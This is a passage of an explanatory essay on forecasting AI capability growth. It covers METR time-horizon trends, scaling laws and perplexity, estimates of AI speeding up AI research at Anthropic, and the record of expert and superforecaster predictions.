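The same paper also models an AI's time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers began training models specifically for reasoning in 2024. In the fitted model, the language-model curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve has its own on 6 June 2026, a year later than the inflection point in the simple fit.

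Ge and colleagues proved that when several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together, growth in their product slows each time one factor flattens and stops after the last one does, as in Moore's breakdown of chip progress. Growth can therefore look roughly exponential for a long time even though every factor will eventually flatten.

This argument resembles the one behind envelope curves but leads to the opposite conclusion. Ayres and Lenz looked at a series of S-curves and expected more to come. Ge and colleagues assumed a fixed number, so their theorem necessarily ends in a plateau. They explain that, under their model, exponential progress ends if breakthroughs stop. The theorem doesn't predict whether they will stop. Predicting that requires looking at what researchers are working on, as did predicting in 1953 what would come after the jet engine.

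Time-horizon data can't yet show whether reasoning has passed its inflection point. METR's November 2026 update came only five months after the fitted date of that point, and an S-curve grows almost as fast, in hours per month, just after its inflection point as just before.

### Growth faster than exponential

Other forecasters think a straight line on METR's chart underestimates future growth. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In one version of the timeline model behind it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

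If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. An endless series of this kind has a finite sum:

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, and the line on the chart is vertical. This date doesn't depend on the starting time horizon, so an AI that starts at one minute and an AI that starts at ten hours would become infinitely capable on the same day. The date is very sensitive to how quickly the doublings shorten. At 5% the line would become vertical after 80 months, and at 15% after about 27.

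G. Harry Stine's curve of travel speeds had the same property when he forecast near-infinite speed by 1982. Unlike an infinite speed, an infinite time horizon is physically possible. It would mean that an AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, which could happen if long tasks are not much harder than a series of shorter ones.

Cotra's essay gives reasons to take a late acceleration seriously. Nobody can usefully divide the debugging of one failing test among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is much easier to split up, and years-long projects nearly always consist of smaller pieces that different people do in parallel. If large projects could be completely divided this way, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully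 work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Her argument makes a late acceleration plausible but gives no date for it and no reason why each doubling should be 10% faster than the last. Another argument for acceleration is that AI could speed up AI research, and the better AI that results could speed it up further.

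Early results fell below the *AI 2027* line. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter called β-redex read the line as reaching an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and β-redex doubted that any model would achieve an eightfold increase in time. No model did, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% time horizon of a little over an hour. The line was therefore too high by a factor of three or four, which is a delay of six to eight months at four months per doubling.

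Part of this gap may come from METR's method. Its formula describes each AI with only two numbers, so it cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) warned in January that an AI's 80% time horizon can therefore fall when the AI improves on the hardest tasks. In METR's March note, reasonable alternative curves raised recent models' 80% time horizons by up to 100% and lowered their 50% time horizons by up to 35%. If its 80% time horizon were doubled, Opus 4.6 would have been behind the *AI 2027* line by less than a factor of two. Comparisons between a forecast and METR's chart depend on which success rate the forecast refers to, because the same model can look late at one rate and early at the other.

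### Why the data fit all three shapes

Among the critiques that Nguyen and Fithian list is an analysis that Jonas Moss posted in February 2026. Its title states the finding: "METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories". A calculation shows why. Take three trends whose first doubling takes four months. In one, each later doubling takes 10% longer than the last, in another every doubling takes the same time, and in the third each takes 10% less:

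| Months from the start | Doublings lengthen | Doublings stay the same | Doublings shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | × 2.8 | × 2.8 | × 2.9 |
| 12 | × 6.7 | × 8 | × 10 |
| 24 | × 31 | × 64 | × 415 |
| 36 | × 107 | × 512 | × 3.8 million |

After a year, the highest trend is only about 55% above the lowest. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so no single measurement could distinguish the three trends at that point. After three years, the trends lead to very different outcomes.

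The full record since 2019 doesn't settle the matter either. Greenblatt's figures of 210, 185 and 135 days could mean that each doubling is a little shorter than the last, or that the pace changed once, when developers began to train models for reasoning, and has been steady since. If the first reading is right, the pace should keep quickening. If the second is right, the doubling time might stay at about four months, or return towards seven once the new kind of training has produced its easiest gains, much as the fall in sequencing costs slowed after 2012. METR found that an exponential fitted better than a hyperbola, a curve that becomes vertical, but that finding covers only models released up to March 2025, when the faster pace was barely a year old.

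Long tasks would help to separate these views, but METR has had trouble providing them. A 1,000-hour task takes one person about six months, and METR prefers to have several people attempt each task. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would go from 12 hours to 1,000 in a little over two years. METR could measure longer tasks by the time a whole team needs, as one of Cotra's colleagues has proposed, but that would start a new scale. Similar changes of measure in Moore's law made it easier for people to say that the trend had continued.

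### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR's original tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best under these conditions. METR acknowledges that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

The November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. However, Newsroom America reported that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such verbal grades can show improvement, but they have no doubling time, so forecasters can't extrapolate them as they do the time horizon. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

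Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. By Naam's estimate, the best models of September 2026 had a time horizon of nearly 27 hours at 80% success on METR's scale. On employees' real research work, the figure was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap was smaller when Naam matched each company's figure to the model its staff were using, but it was still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. OpenAI's internal figure had also grown much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend suggested.

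The 27-hour figure is not METR's own measurement but Naam's conversion from another index, which combines many benchmarks. It is well beyond the 16 hours up to which METR trusted its own results. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible to complete, which would lower the internal time horizons. But neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of 30-fold or more. Advertised genome prices similarly differed from hospitals' bills, because the advertised price covered only the part of the job that machines had made cheap. Four months of internal data are too few to estimate a growth rate for ordinary work, and a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. If the gap keeps widening, a forecaster who wants to know when AI can take over a given job will need a separate trend for that job.

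## Forecasting AI from its inputs and from expert judgment

METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, and METR is running short of tasks long enough to extend them. A forecaster can instead start from what goes into an AI model, such as computing power and better training methods, or ask well-informed people when they expect AI to reach a given capability. The inputs are fairly easy to forecast, because data centres take years to build and companies plan their computing power that far ahead. The capabilities of a model built from those inputs are much harder to forecast.

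### From computing power to prediction error

Developers first train a language model to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

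Loss falls as developers use more computing power, and it follows a simple formula, a scaling law:

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ

Here *C* is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. *E* is the level that the loss approaches as compute grows without limit. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to estimate a more detailed version of the formula. Their constants put *E* at 1.69 and imply an *α* of about 0.154. For Chinchilla, the large model they built to test their results, more compute would have had this effect:

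| Training compute | Part of the loss above *E* | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 10 times as much | 0.17 | 1.86 |
| 100 times as much | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.09 | 1.78 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 30% of a language model's loss above *E*, the level that further scaling cannot reduce. Developers use these scaling curves to plan expensive training runs. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

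Nobody has observed *E* directly. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, reanalysed DeepMind's data in 2024 and estimated *E* at 1.82, which would leave Chinchilla only 0.16 above it. Fitted floors have the same weakness as the fitted ceilings of S-curves, since measurements made far from a limit give little information about where the curve will flatten.

*E* is also a lower bound on prediction error, and it doesn't limit what a model can do. It exists because text is partly unpredictable. Even a highly intelligent reader couldn't know which name comes after "My neighbour's dog is called". A large gain in ability may barely change the loss. For example, if one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a difficult argument, and a model goes from giving those tokens a 1% chance to giving them 99%, its average loss falls by less than 0.0005.

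Forecasts of ability from inputs have therefore gone badly wrong even when the scaling law was right. In 2021 the researchers who created MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, plotted scores against model size and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable numbers) to reach 40%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022 with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. Google trained it further on mathematical text, prompted it to write out its working, and took the most common of many answers. The 2021 extrapolation had assumed that methods would stay the same, as Simon Newcomb had when he wrote about flying machines.

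*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains how to forecast from the loss as a whole. A judge reads a text and looks for signs that a machine wrote it. The further a model's loss is above *E*, the more evidence each token gives the judge, so halving the gap doubles the length of text that can pass as human. With an *α* of 0.154, halving the gap takes about 90 times as much compute. Liu concluded that a model able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, models were resolving open mathematical problems at a tiny fraction of that cost. Perfect imitation of scientists would be sufficient to do their work, but much of that work doesn't require it.

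### What could stop the inputs growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Developers also found ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, collects three estimates of how long it takes to halve the compute needed for a given performance. Epoch AI's is eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's is six, and one by Gundlach and colleagues is seven and a half. These estimates are less certain than their closeness suggests, because Amodei called his a guess and Epoch AI's range ran from 5 to 14 months.

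As in Moore's breakdown of chip progress, the two sources of growth multiply. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient, the combined effect equals a 13.5-fold yearly increase in compute, and the gap above *E* shrinks by a third a year. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, the gap would shrink by 16% a year. But methods would probably improve more slowly then, because researchers test new ideas on the same chips.

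In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that various limits would allow by 2030. The last column shows when compute would reach each limit if it grew 4.5-fold a year from GPT-4's level in 2023:

| Limit | Largest run, compared with GPT-4 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 10,000 times | 2029 |
| Chip production | 50,000 times | 2030 |
| Training data | 80,000 times | 2030 |
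| Delays in passing data between chips | 1,000,000 times | 2032 |

The highest limit is a hundred times the lowest, but compute would reach them only three years apart. At this pace, misestimating a limit by a factor of five moves its date by about a year. A forecaster can therefore expect the growth of compute to slow around 2030 without knowing exactly what will slow it. The date would change if companies built power plants faster or spent their compute on something other than pretraining.

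Money could run out sooner. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016. At that rate, a $100 million run becomes an $8 billion run in five years. Revenue has so far grown fast enough to attract the investment. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

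The apparent trend break in those figures could come from adding two steady trends together. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, starting at a tenth of its size, grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The combined growth rate rises because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year, but it can't exceed tenfold.

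Efficiency may not improve smoothly either. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* describes a model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a fiftyfold gain would take nearly four years. A forecaster who assumes a given ability requires a large training run can be badly out of date once somebody finds a more efficient training method.

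### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the kind of figures that AI companies usually keep secret. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. He proposed that companies agree on a series of limits and not cross the next one until they reach a set milestone in monitoring how their AI behaves.

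OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to resolve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. When the chart of these results came out, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

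The chart also has a sharp bend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the old rate and 11 months at the new one. Anyone who had extended the old line would have expected models of that quality in the 2030s.

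The bend has several possible explanations. AI may have begun to speed up OpenAI's research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case, the steep line resembles the fall in sequencing costs after 2008, when laboratories were switching machines, and extending the line far would be a mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

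Two indexes of AI capability, however, stayed on trend at the same time. In a research note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning. The opposite mismatch had occurred earlier. Pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out, yet in those years OpenAI's models went from completing tasks of a few minutes to completing tasks of several hours.

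Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the physicists who first described scaling laws for language models, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit. It misses everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, and developers can shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test. A cap on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

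Kaplan supported this with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of them:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but ranks third in capability, behind o1 and o3, because OpenAI trained those two to reason. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity can rank two models wrongly even on the questions used to measure it. For example, if two models answer ten yes-or-no questions, one might give every right answer a 60% chance, so it gets all ten right with an average loss of 0.51. The other might give nine right answers a 99% chance and the tenth a 2%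 chance, so it gets one wrong but has a lower average loss of 0.40.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity doesn't measure. He compared open reasoning models whose underlying language models had the same perplexity, and found that their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, a forecast based on pretraining alone would leave out about half the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, particularly if a cap on perplexity made companies put all their effort into other kinds of training.

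### When AI speeds up AI research

Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design chips, for example, but for decades that feedback was weak enough for the trend to stay fairly steady. AI could take over most AI research, and the pace of progress would then depend on how advanced AI already was.

Suppose that each doubling of AI ability also doubles the speed of research, but that the next doubling takes more work because researchers have used up the easy ideas. What matters is how quickly the work grows:

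| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 15 | 19 | 23 |

Progress stays on a constant trend only if the two effects cancel exactly. While people did all the research, a steady trend required only steady growth in staff, money and compute. Once AI does much of the research, a forecaster has less reason to expect the past rate to continue and needs to know which row of the table is most accurate.

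Bottlenecks limit the feedback. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and the remaining 20% took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. The remaining work might be waiting for large training runs to finish, or making decisions that people insist on making themselves.

METR has made the most direct attempt to measure this. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. On Anthropic's capability index, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and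 other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes these numbers.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, so a forecast based on compute alone would have missed the change.

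Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Forecasters would most want to check this finding because it affects which row of the table applies.

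Anthropic had been more cautious in public, writing in August that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of that report, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. An outside forecaster relying on the public statement would have dated the change too late.

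Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's published figure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output rises less than eightfold. In a simple economic model where coding counts for a third of the work and everything else for two thirds, output rises by the cube root of eight, which is 2. Kwa tried several models, and all gave a factor above 2, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. That assumption may not hold, because AI may well write longer code than people do. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

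There are also reasons to doubt that feedback explains the whole speed-up. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. AI research assistants also can't explain an earlier break in the trend. Using data going back to 2022, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that this was at least 18 months before AI gave researchers any real help. Popst attributes the fast progress to companies scaling up new training methods from a very low base, and thinks it may end when those methods become as expensive as pretraining.

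Both accounts make it riskier to assume a constant trend. If the break of April 2024 and the one that METR dates to late 2025 are both real, AI has had two breaks in less than five years. If breaks occur at random at that rate, the chance of another within two years is 58%, compared with 18% at the rate seen in DNA sequencing. Two events are very little evidence for estimating a rate, and the next break could be a slowdown.

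The uncertainty grows quickly with the length of the forecast. Suppose time horizons had been doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth a year, and this growth then sped up by the factor METR estimated for Anthropic. Over the next year, time horizons would grow 15-fold if that factor were 1.3, 64-fold if it were 2, and 512-fold if it were 3.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Mathematics gives the clearest record of dated AI forecasts, because everyone can agree on whether a model has solved a problem. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model to score about 13% on the MATH benchmark in mid-2022 and to pass 50% only in 2025. Minerva passed 50% in June 2022. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress in image recognition, predicting a score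 of 70% for resisting deliberately misleading pictures when the result was 67%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, a forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters were people with outstanding records in Philip Tetlock's earlier tournaments. One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. On this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

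Knowledge of the field helped here, although the experts still underestimated the pace of progress. Two well-known AI safety researchers did about as well or slightly better when they gave odds on the same medal in early 2022. Paul Christiano, who expected fairly smooth progress, gave it an 8% chance by the end of 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, gave it at least 16%.

Models moved on to open research problems within about a year of the medal. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they clearly no longer had this weakness, since they could now solve important open problems in mathematics.

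In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published new forecasts for a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The errors on mathematics suggest that these dates are too late. But to reach this milestone AI must outperform professionals in even the hardest occupation, and forecasts about whole jobs have a different track record.

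### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis the following year. Tesla began a robotaxi service in June 2025, with a few cars in one city, each carrying an employee. Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists five years later.

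Both forecasts involved a threshold of reliability. Suppose a car needs human help once every 100 miles, and its makers can remove the driver only when it needs help once every million miles. Even if the car's reliability doubles every year, which is impressive progress, it will take more than 13 years to reach that threshold, though the car will look nearly finished in every demonstration until then. A mathematical result, by contrast, needs only one successful attempt, and the failed ones do little harm.

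Forecasts about office work have had similar problems. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was far from true across the software industry, though he maintained that it was true of many teams at Anthropic. Test results can make such forecasts seem closer to coming true than they are. In March 2026 METR found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic checks, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*.

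A forecast can overestimate progress on one measure and underestimate it on another. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted that time horizons would rise faster than they did in its first year. But METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up in research came several months earlier than the scenario predicted, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Trends against judgment

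In older collections of scored forecasts, numerical trends were more accurate than expert opinion. In AI, whether trends do better depends more on which trend the forecaster picked. The MATH extrapolation from model size was wrong by 23 orders of magnitude, far worse than anyone's judgment. Trends in measured ability have done better. AI's own skill at forecasting is a good test because two organisations have measured it against people's.

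People who extended the trend on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, as Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled forecasters. The other series comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that pits a team of AI bots against professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals:

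| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

By summer 2026 the difference was far too small to be statistically significant, although someone who extended the first four scores would have expected the bots to fall further behind. The scores are noisy because each season has different questions, and four are too few to establish a slope. The ForecastBench trend gave the right date for the same development.

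Cotra's time-horizon forecast of January 2026 combined a trend with judgment. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Her adjustment was in the right direction but much too small, as she decided within weeks. The faster trend since 2024 would have given her 48 hours. METR's tasks at the time could not measure horizons that long, so the exact error may never be known.

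Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but by March she thought it was about right again. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that for the first time she knew of no solid trend that ruled out full automation in the near future. Extrapolations give very different dates. A simple model that Kwa published in February put 99% automation in about 2032. In November, Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's internal figures and found that AI research could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

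Experts also underestimated the speed-up itself. Ryan Greenblatt, who had tracked the shortening doubling times in 2025, expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's central estimate was 2, so Greenblatt's forecast was only slightly closer than a constant trend, which assumes a factor of 1. He could not have corrected it from public data. Mowshowitz argues that results from publicly available models could still be read as a steady trend with a single jump, and that the acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic had not released.
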